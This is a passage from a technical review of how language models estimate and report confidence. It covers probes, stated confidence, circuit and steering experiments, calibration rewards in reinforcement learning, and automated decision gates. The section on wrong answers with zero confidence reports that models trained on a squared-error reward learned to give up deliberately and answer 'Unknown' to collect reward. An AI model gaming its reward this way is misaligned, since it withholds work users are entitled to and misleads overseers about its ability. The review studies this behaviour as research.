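Ghosh and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they scored three kinds of estimate on the same 842 questions, which covered facts and mathematics. An estimate with higher resolution better separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Estimate | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Extra text generated per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
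| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 | A short reply |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 | None |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 | Ten answers |

The models got 28% of these questions right, so always reporting 28% would give a Brier score of 0.202. Sampling improved on this by about 0.056 and the probe by 0.050, so the probe achieved roughly 90% of sampling's gain without generating any extra text. Stated confidence had the best ECE mainly because its values stayed close to the average accuracy.

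Stated confidence may be a stronger alternative to probes in other models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence in models from two families, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. The test did not include a probe, and these figures are imprecise because it had only 100 trivia questions, of which the models got nine and eight wrong.

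Probes need labelled answers for training, whereas stated confidence and sampling need them only for calibration. The training set can sometimes be small. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 labelled answers, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of about 48,500. Long answers take more work to label because a person or another model has to check every entity, but Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long ones.

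Once trained, a probe adds almost no running time. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, measured at most 6.7 milliseconds per prediction for five probes on Llama-2-7B, while generating an answer took about 4.3 seconds. Lack of access to commercial models' activations is a bigger obstacle. A separate observer model avoids this problem but has to process all the text again.

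### The role of interpretability research

Most of the successful probes needed only activations and labels. Obeso and colleagues mention earlier work that found activation patterns that track whether a model recognises a name, but they trained their probe on labelled examples without using those patterns. Detectors that relied more on interpretability, such as ReDeEP and the sparse autoencoder, did no better than a linear probe in Dubanowska and colleagues' tests.

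The best counterexample is the logit lens, whose features beat raw activations in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset in *LLM Microscope*. However, the logit-lens classifier used features from every layer while the raw-activation classifier used only one layer, which may explain part of the gain. On TriviaQA, the most useful features came from the final layer, where they measure the model's ordinary token probabilities.

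Studies of how activations differ between true and false answers have also helped explain why simple probes work. Using supplied answers, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that removing the difference between the average activations for true and false answers reduced detection to chance. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat 12 more complex designs. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also got the best results with linear probes. However, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that non-linear probes are better at flagging individual tokens.

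## Causal experiments on how models form and report confidence

To test whether a model uses the information that probes detect, researchers change its activations in one of three main ways.

Ablation removes the output of one part of the network by replacing it with zeros or with its average over many inputs. If the model's confidence changes, that part contributed to that confidence.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, which drops to 0.1 when researchers blank out the name in the question. If putting back one layer's original activations raises the probability to 0.45, the patch has restored half of the lost probability.

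Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. The vector is often the difference between average activations in two conditions, such as high and low stated confidence. Researchers can scale it up to steer more strongly, or reverse its sign to steer in the opposite direction.

All three methods can give misleading results. Networks often have backup pathways, so ablating a part the model normally uses may have no effect. A strong intervention can also damage the model in general, so careful researchers repeat it on parts that should not matter.

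### Confidence in the answer

An early study, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), examined "entropy neurons", units in the last layer that spread out a model's token probabilities with little effect on which token is most likely. Just before the network computes the logits, it rescales its activations to a standard size. Entropy neurons write in directions that contribute very little to any logit directly, but they make the activations larger, so the rescaling shrinks everything else. If they doubled the size of the activations, the logits would halve, as they do in temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.

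The researchers found such neurons in models of up to seven billion parameters from several model families. To test the neurons in GPT-2 Small, they gave the model the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row. The model predicts the second copy very confidently. When the researchers stopped one neuron from rising above its average level on the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, this neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented large losses on confident errors. The study explains part of how token probabilities arise, but it did not produce a new confidence score to compare with a low-compute baseline.

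In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy and confidence depend on the same circuits (sets of internal parts that together produce a behaviour). For each of eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, they trained a probe on last-layer activations to predict how many of 32 sampled answers would be right. They then intervened at many places in the network and compared how this affected the model's answers and the probe's predictions.

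In the patching experiment, the researchers predicted that restoring a layer would bring back the same fraction of the lost answer probability and the lost probe confidence, such as half of each. This rule explained more than 60% of the variance in answer probability in most cases. In the ablation experiment, which removed one layer at a time, a similar rule explained a median of 33% of the variance. It did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

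Teplica and colleagues conclude that the same parts of the network handle both answering and estimating confidence, at least for recalling facts. However, the probe reads the last layer, which depends on all the earlier ones, so damage to an earlier layer is likely to affect both the answer and the probe. They acknowledge that removing some layers leaves the model unable to write coherent text. They did not test whether their probe beat an estimate that takes less computation.

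### Where stated confidence comes from

A model that states its confidence could work it out when asked, or it could retrieve something it stored while finishing the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the later request for a rating.

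Steering at the line break nevertheless moved the rating up or down, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon also moved the rating, but at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break, or at the last token before the answer, where the model predicts how the answer begins.

The researchers also copied line-break activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence question, even though that question and its answer stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence question did not lower the rating.

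In a further test, the researchers prevented the colon from drawing on particular earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking its access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control condition. The model therefore does not seem to work out its confidence from scratch when asked. With a longer prompt, blocking access to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information reached the colon through the many tokens in between.

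The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with one exception, in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could decode confidence and correctness from activations at tokens where steering had no effect.

The stored signal contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the line-break activations at one layer. The researchers describe the signal as a richer evaluation of the answer. However, Gemma's stated confidence was worse at separating correct from incorrect answers (AUROC 0.71) than average token probability (0.75), a baseline that takes little compute.

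### Circuits that inflate stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of misplaced confidence in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions the models had answered wrongly, replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one, and kept the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high confidence ratings (such as 90) over low ones (such as 10). They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to that preference.

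Removing the 3,000 most important connections from each network, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers.

A control experiment on Qwen showed that this circuit does not detect errors. Replacing the model's answer with the correct one reduced the preference by 8.5 points, and replacing it with a different wrong answer of the same type reduced it by nearly as much, 7.7 points. Both replacements led to the same ten top components. In these cases, the model was confident because the answer was its own, whether or not it was right.

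Zhao and colleagues also looked for the circuit that retrieves facts in the same model, and found that only three of its top ten components were also in the confidence circuit. In *SCIURus*, Teplica's team measured a probe's confidence, while Zhao's team measured the number that the model reports, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A network may hold useful information about correctness in the parts that produce its answers, while other parts push its stated confidence upwards. Zhao's result covers only selected errors by small models, and Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 shows that stated confidence can still carry some information about correctness.

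The researchers then used steering to reduce overconfidence, subtracting a fraction of the confidence-raising signal from ten components. They compared this with standard corrections that don't change the network. One of these, Platt scaling, converts stated confidence into a probability by fitting an S-shaped curve with two parameters. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model and test | Unmodified | Best steering | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
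|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA (short factual questions) | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.302 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen (Google searches) | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.304 | 0.016 |

Steering greatly reduced ECE, but Platt scaling, a baseline that needs little compute, reduced it further in all four cases. The comparison even favoured steering, because the table reports results at the steering strength that worked best on the test questions, while the researchers fitted Platt scaling on separate questions. They say they did not aim to outperform existing corrections, and they treat the improvement as further evidence that they found the right circuit.

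For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger steering probably made the confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Detecting errors without correcting them

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used a probe to find a direction in each model's activations that separates right answers from wrong ones. Steering along that direction corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength they tested. They used seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, six strengths and 500 trivia questions, and steered at one layer just before the answer began.

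A result of exactly zero is surprising, especially since the researchers also report it when the model chose its tokens partly at random, which should have made some wrong answers right by luck. The steering may not have worked as intended, so the experiment is weak evidence that correction is impossible.

The probes also performed worse than a baseline that takes little compute. In the five largest models, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for the probe. The largest gap was 0.10, for Pythia-6.9B (the abstract gives it as 0.157). Roy and colleagues see the probe's main advantage as its ability to flag a question before the model writes anything.

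Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, ran a more informative steering test on medical questions, using three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. They steered either the neurons most closely associated with hallucination or randomly chosen ones. Steering the selected neurons changed the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for the random ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.010. Stronger steering did not reliably change how often the models were right. Targeted steering had no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but some of these tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to rule out a modest effect.

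This result may be explained by the signal being spread across many neurons. For Llama 3.1, a probe using 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe. If hundreds of neurons carry much the same information, changing a few of them may have little effect.

Unlike Roy's probes, these probes beat token probability in all four models, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 compared with 0.27 to 0.76. The lead is partly an artefact, because token probability scored 0.27 for PMC-LLaMA-7B, far below chance. Reversing the score would give 0.73, close to the probe's 0.77.

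The researchers also pooled datasets with very different error rates, so a probe can score well by recognising the type of question, as with the RAGTruth detectors in the previous section. Meditron-7B, for example, hallucinated on 74% of the questions in one exam dataset but on only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on the pooled questions, but only 0.61 and 0.58 within the two exam datasets, compared with 0.94 and 0.85 within the other two.

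Detection may also be easier than correction because steering cannot supply a fact the model never learned, even though the model's activations may reflect that it is guessing. Steering is more likely to help when the model has learned the right answer but tends to repeat a popular misconception. Inference-time intervention, an earlier method that Roy and colleagues discuss, improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of such misconceptions. Vankadaru and colleagues also leave open whether changing several layers or whole circuits would work better.

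### Measuring how much steering an answer withstands

Steering can also measure uncertainty instead of trying to correct errors. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, the October 2026 proposal described in the first section, does this in three steps:

1. Find the token that the last ten layers most often point to just before the model answers. An interpretability tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a layer's activations affect later output, provides this token and a steering direction for it.
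2. Steer those layers towards and away from the token, starting at 1% of the size of the activations and increasing in steps of one percentage point, up to 50%.
3. Record the smallest push that changes the meaning of the answer. A small value counts as high uncertainty.

For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the average push needed was 15% for right answers and 5% for wrong ones. The table shows AUROC, averaged over three models, for the method and for average token entropy, a low-compute baseline that requires no extra text.

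| Test | Steering | Token entropy | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.735 | 0.813 | 0.828 |
| PopQA | 0.701 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.671 | 0.695 | 0.724 |
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 0.629 | 0.687 | 0.668 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.576 | 0.515 | 0.570 |

Used alone, the steering method beat token entropy only on TruthfulQA, where both did poorly. Adding it to entropy improved results on four of the five tests, usually slightly. One answer can require up to 100 extra runs of the model, which is a lot of computation for that gain.

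A training experiment tested whether learning a fact makes a model's answer harder to change. After the researchers trained Llama on text about selected people, places and other subjects, its accuracy on questions about them rose from 11% to 55%. The average push needed to change the newly correct answers rose from 4.0% to 7.2%, while the push needed on questions about other subjects fell slightly. The evidence from Qwen is less clear, because the push rose by 1.6 points for subjects absent from the training text, almost as much as the 1.8 points for subjects in it.

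*U-Space* (2026) also derives uncertainty from a model's internal states, but without repeated runs. It identifies a small set of directions in the activations and measures each token along them, which shows where in a chain of reasoning the uncertainty arises. It also raises the question of how much of an estimator's success comes from answer length alone, so length could serve as another low-compute baseline for such methods.

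### Error estimates for interpretability findings

Researchers can estimate how uncertain a claim about a circuit is. The circuit they find depends on choices such as the wording of the prompt and the cutoff for dropping weak connections. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the analysis under different settings and counts how often each connection appears. A connection that appears under 18 of 20 settings would have a stability of 0.9. Stability measures how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, but it cannot show that the connection affects the model's behaviour, because a method can make the same mistake under every setting.

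Zhao and colleagues made similar checks on their overconfidence circuit in Qwen. When they reworded the request for a confidence rating in three ways, six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same. The size of the effect was less stable, ranging from 3.4 to 10.6 points across all four wordings. Changing which numbers counted as high or low confidence replaced at most one of the ten components.

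The importance of individual components is also hard to measure because their effects overlap. When Zhao's team removed ten components from Qwen one at a time, the reductions in its preference for high ratings added up to about 20.3 points. Removing all ten at once reduced that preference by only 8.5 points.

Permutation tests estimate how easily a pattern could arise by chance. For each combination of model and dataset, Teplica and colleagues shuffled which layer went with which effect 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data fitted their rule as well as the real data did. They shuffled each type of layer separately, so that a general difference between types could not produce the result.

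Vankadaru and colleagues used the bootstrap, recalculating their probes' AUROC on many random resamples of the test questions. The 95% intervals were only about 0.01 wide, but they account only for random variation in which questions were sampled. Every resample contained the same mixture of easy and hard datasets, so the intervals could not be used to detect that pooling the datasets had raised the scores.

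Testing many models also increases the risk of a false positive. For each of seven models, Roy and colleagues tested whether the probe worked better before the answer than a few tokens into it. Two of the p-values were below 0.05, and the lower was 0.012. Neither result passes a Holm–Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, because with seven tests it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Roy and colleagues, however, write that the 0.012 result remains significant after this correction.

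## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them against an answer key, and training makes the answers with above-average reward more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it favours a guess over "I don't know", as do the benchmark scores that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model reports, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a right answer the model was sure of.

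### The effect of rewarding only correctness

Training of this kind tends to make models more confident, including when they are wrong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence increased during training, and a measure of its overconfidence on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used ordinary reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA that supplies several paragraphs of text with each question. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other tests, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. They write in the abstract that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but in these results ECE worsened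 only outside the training task.

Even on HotpotQA, the trained model's confidence contained no useful information. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores a model with 63% accuracy would get by reporting 100% confidence in every answer. ECE had fallen only because accuracy had risen. The model had not been trained to report its confidence, so the researchers obtained it by adding a sentence after the model's answer.

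### A reward for correctness and calibration

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to have the model state a confidence $c$ with each answer and to subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-(1-c)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -c^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

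The last term is zero when $c = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best report is the true probability. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average with an honest report, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Reporting 100% for the first answer would lower its expected reward to 0.20.

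This reward is closely related to the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues, which gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. Suppose a model that reports $c$ counts as answering at every threshold below $c$ and abstaining at every higher one. Giving each threshold the weight $2(1-t)$ and adding up the scores produces

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

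for right and wrong answers, exactly as in the formula above. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that other positive weights also produce rewards that favour both accuracy and honest confidence. The designer can choose weights that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse. In most of their experiments, the trained models' errors leaned in the intended direction.

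### Wrong answers with zero confidence

The correctness term is essential because without it, a model could maximize its reward by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Such an answer would get a reward of 0, the highest possible under the squared error alone, because the model correctly predicted that it would be wrong. The reward in that case is the negative of the Brier score, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right gets $-p(1-p)$ on average if the model honestly reports $p$ as its confidence, or −0.24 when $p = 0.6$.

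In July 2026, Tan and colleagues showed that models learn this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. The table gives accuracy on some test questions. "Reduced HotpotQA" has two paragraphs removed at random, and its hard questions have lost both paragraphs they need.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Reduced HotpotQA, easy | Reduced HotpotQA, hard |
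|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus the squared error | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

With the squared error counted twice, the best expected reward is $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. The model then gains by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. On the reduced HotpotQA, accuracy fell by about half on hard questions but much less on easy ones. On DeepMath, the model gave up on everything, including easy problems that it got right 53% of the time when trained for correctness alone. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On BigMath, the same reward did little harm, and Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model will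 exploit the reward.

The negative log-likelihood has the same weakness when used alone, and adding a fixed reward for correctness does not fully remove it. The penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the reported confidence approaches zero, so for questions with a very low chance of success, a wrong answer always has a higher expected reward. In practice, a small weight on the log-likelihood term was enough to avoid the problem. With a weight of about 0.19, Tan and colleagues kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training.

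### Results within and outside the training tasks

Damani and colleagues compared their reward with correctness-only training, which they tested both on its own and with a separate confidence estimator added afterward. One estimator was a second 7B model that they trained to judge whether answers were right, and another was a linear probe on the last layer. Each table cell gives the result on the training task, then the average over other tasks.

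| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Correctness only | 63.0% → 53.9% | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model | 63.0% → 53.9% | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.66 → 0.58 |
| The same, with a probe | 63.0% → 53.9% | 0.10 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.53 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% → 56.2% | 0.03 → 0.21 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| Correctness only | 72.9% → 52.5% | 0.26 → 0.49 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
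| The same, with a second model | 72.9% → 52.5% | 0.10 → 0.33 | 0.78 → 0.55 |
| The same, with a probe | 72.9% → 52.5% | 0.13 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.53 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 72.7% → 50.9% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.67 → 0.60 |

The combined reward left accuracy on the training tasks almost unchanged. Its clearest advantage was on unfamiliar tasks, where it produced the best calibration and discrimination after both kinds of training. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the ECE on these tasks, 0.21 to 0.25, is still high. The model could also give several incompatible answers to an unfamiliar question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

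The gains on the training tasks look smaller beside simple baselines. On HotpotQA, always reporting 62% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the model trained with the new reward. The average token probability of the correctness-only model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on the same task, slightly better than the new-reward model's 0.69. Token probability had an ECE of 0.36, but Platt scaling, which the researchers did not apply to it, might have corrected much of that error. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

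The model also writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence. Leaving out this analysis raised the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened responses from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

For mathematics, the researchers also tried a warm-up stage in which the model learned to imitate 500 analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks, with an ECE of 0.18, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. They suspect the warm-up erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

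*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. For a patient with fever who coughs up blood, the model might report tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. On a medical diagnosis test, a set of three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. The set also took about a third as much text. However, its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, both the set and its first answer improved.

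### Getting models to use the whole scale

A reward can only reinforce confidence values that the model writes. As the first section described, Wang and colleagues found that models rarely report low confidence, and that training with this kind of reward lowered ECE without improving AUROC. They attribute the lack of improvement in AUROC to how rarely models report low confidence. If nearly all of a model's sampled responses give a confidence of 90% or 95%, training has almost no examples of wrong answers that earned a higher reward because the stated confidence was 20%.

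*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gets around this by calculating confidence directly from the network with a deterministic formula, instead of training the number the model writes. Training can then adjust the calculated value in small steps by gradient descent, without relying on the model to write a better number by chance. The method also gives more weight to surprising results, such as confident mistakes. Its developers report better accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming than with the alternatives they tested.

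*Prospective Hindsight* (October 2026) has the model predict its success in advance, then trains it on the gap between the prediction and the outcome. It reports gains in performance and calibration on single-answer tasks and on a multi-step personal-assistant task. The main kind of miscalibration differed between the two settings, so results on short questions may not carry over to agents.

Findings differ on whether calibration training reduces accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods made Qwen3-8B less accurate. Damani and colleagues saw a loss of less than one percentage point on the training tasks. Tan and colleagues found that the effect depended on the reward. On easy DeepMath problems, training with a reward that combined correctness and calibration gave 51% accuracy, compared with 53% for correctness alone, while a variant that heavily penalizes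 overconfidence gave 33%.

### Training with a calibrated judge

Calibration can also be a property of the reward itself. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a November study from the company FuturixAI, replaced the answer key with a decision model, which returns probabilities over options declared in advance instead of generating text. The training works in four steps:

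1. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. The 26-billion-parameter decision model estimates the probability that each final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. It does this twice with the options in opposite orders, and the two results are averaged to cancel any preference for the first option.
3. Platt scaling, fitted beforehand on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, corrects the probability.
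4. The corrected probability is the reward.

The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, after 100 training steps. The "ordinary judge" is the language model from which the company built its decision model. This judge had the same correction, but its probabilities came from its next-token predictions.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
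| Decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The decision model's probabilities remained fairly well calibrated on the small model's changing answers, with an expected calibration error of 0.074 compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The difference between the two judges was 1.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1), and each reward had only one training run, so this does not show that better calibration produced a better student. Much of the gain may have come from having a large model teach a much smaller one.

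The decision model was overconfident on difficult problems. When training used only problems that the small model mostly failed, the decision model gave answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. The small model then reached 74.1% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite an earlier experiment that used the commercial model Jev to supply rewards but did not measure calibration during training. They did not measure whether the small model's stated confidence improved in their own study.

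### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

A model that reports better confidence may have learned to detect its errors, or just to track something simpler that usually goes with being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tested this in September 2026 in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and they tested the models on topics that did not appear in training.

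Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the first figure comes from written percentages and the second from a linear probe that the researchers trained together with the model.

The researchers then compared the predictions with the models' consistency, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency, calculated as one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum, is 0.88.

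On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It gave high confidence to many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, which closely resemble the harder multiplications and easy additions in the training set. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, their predictions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

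The same pattern held for individual questions. The further a question was in meaning from the training data, the more the prediction reflected consistency rather than accuracy. Models learned to follow consistency early in training and learned how accurate they were on particular topics later. Yax and colleagues compare the first skill to reading one's own state of mind, and the second to an outside observer's knowledge of which subjects someone is good at.

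These results come from multiple-choice questions that the models answered without written reasoning, so they may not apply to reasoning models. They do suggest a limit similar to that of semantic entropy. If a model has learned a misconception as firmly as a fact, training it on other topics is unlikely to lower its confidence in the misconception.

### A failed experiment and its repair

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on examples of the confidence it should state, rather than using rewards. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The aim was to capture the information from ten samples in a single response.

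Cacioli preregistered the plan, including a filter that kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers. The experiment failed. The AUROC of stated confidence on 1,000 new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly every example with a low confidence target, so the model learned to say 95% almost every time.

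In a second attempt, outside the registered plan, Cacioli removed the filter. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained with the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501. But the model now used only two confidence values in practice, 5% and 95%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it marked 95% and 22.3% of those it marked 5%, so its ECE was about 0.18. Accuracy was still only 49.7%. The AUROC was 0.616 on MMLU, which was not part of training. Cacioli presents the repair as exploratory, and it needs replication on new questions because it was tested on the same ones as the failed version.

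Cacioli describes the targets as the model's consistency and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for them. However, counting right answers requires an answer key, so sampling could not achieve this figure in use. It is more relevant to compare the repaired model's AUROC of 0.774 with estimates that take little compute to get from the unmodified model. The entropy of the unmodified model's first token had an AUROC of 0.701, but a linear probe reached 0.805 on the last layer and 0.837 on a middle one. Fine-tuning therefore recovered less information than was already available in the activations, and it also reduced accuracy. Its advantage is that users can read the result without access to the model's internals.

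### The role of interpretability

Hardly any of this work depended on knowing how models represent confidence. The rewards come from forecasting theory and require only an answer, a stated confidence level and a way to check the answer. Cacioli cites the studies of stored confidence and overconfidence circuits in the previous section as reasons to think that models contain information that they don't report. However, the fine-tuning method used only sampled answers and did not target any of the components found in those studies.

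Interpretability methods contributed more to understanding the results. Yax and colleagues worried that their probe, which read the network's final output, might just be copying the answer probabilities, so they repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The predictions still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy on arithmetic, which suggests that the ability to follow accuracy there depends on later layers.

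No one has run the same test on models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward. These models reached an AUROC of 0.68 on unfamiliar tasks, which shows that some ability to separate right from wrong answers carried over from HotpotQA. A general ability to estimate how consistently they would give the same answer could explain this result. Measuring the confidence they assign to errors they repeat in every sample would show whether they had learned anything more.

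## Software that acts on a model's stated probabilities

A program can use a model's confidence to decide automatically what to do next. For example, an accounts system might ask a model whether to pay, hold or reject an invoice. If the model's preferred option has a high enough probability, the system carries it out. Otherwise, it passes the invoice to a clerk or a stronger model. Rafe and Das (2026) call this an automated decision gate in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*.

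### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let $E$ be the cost of a wrong action and $R$ the cost of a review, and suppose that reviewers are always right. Accepting an answer with probability $p$ of being right costs $(1-p)E$ on average, so the program should accept it when

$$(1-p)E < R, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

If a wrong payment costs 40 dollars and a review costs 2 dollars, the threshold is 0.95. Accepting an answer with a stated probability of 0.97 costs 1.20 dollars on average, which is less than a review, while accepting one at 0.90 costs 4 dollars. If reviewers got one invoice in 40 wrong, a review would cost 3 dollars on average and the threshold would drop to 0.925.

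The calculation depends on calibration. If answers marked 0.97 are right only 90% of the time, the program loses an average of 4 dollars on each, twice the cost of a review. People may not notice the loss, because no one reviews these answers.

### Jev and what its developer claims

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a decision model built for such gates. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the company's founder describes it as the first "System One" model, after psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

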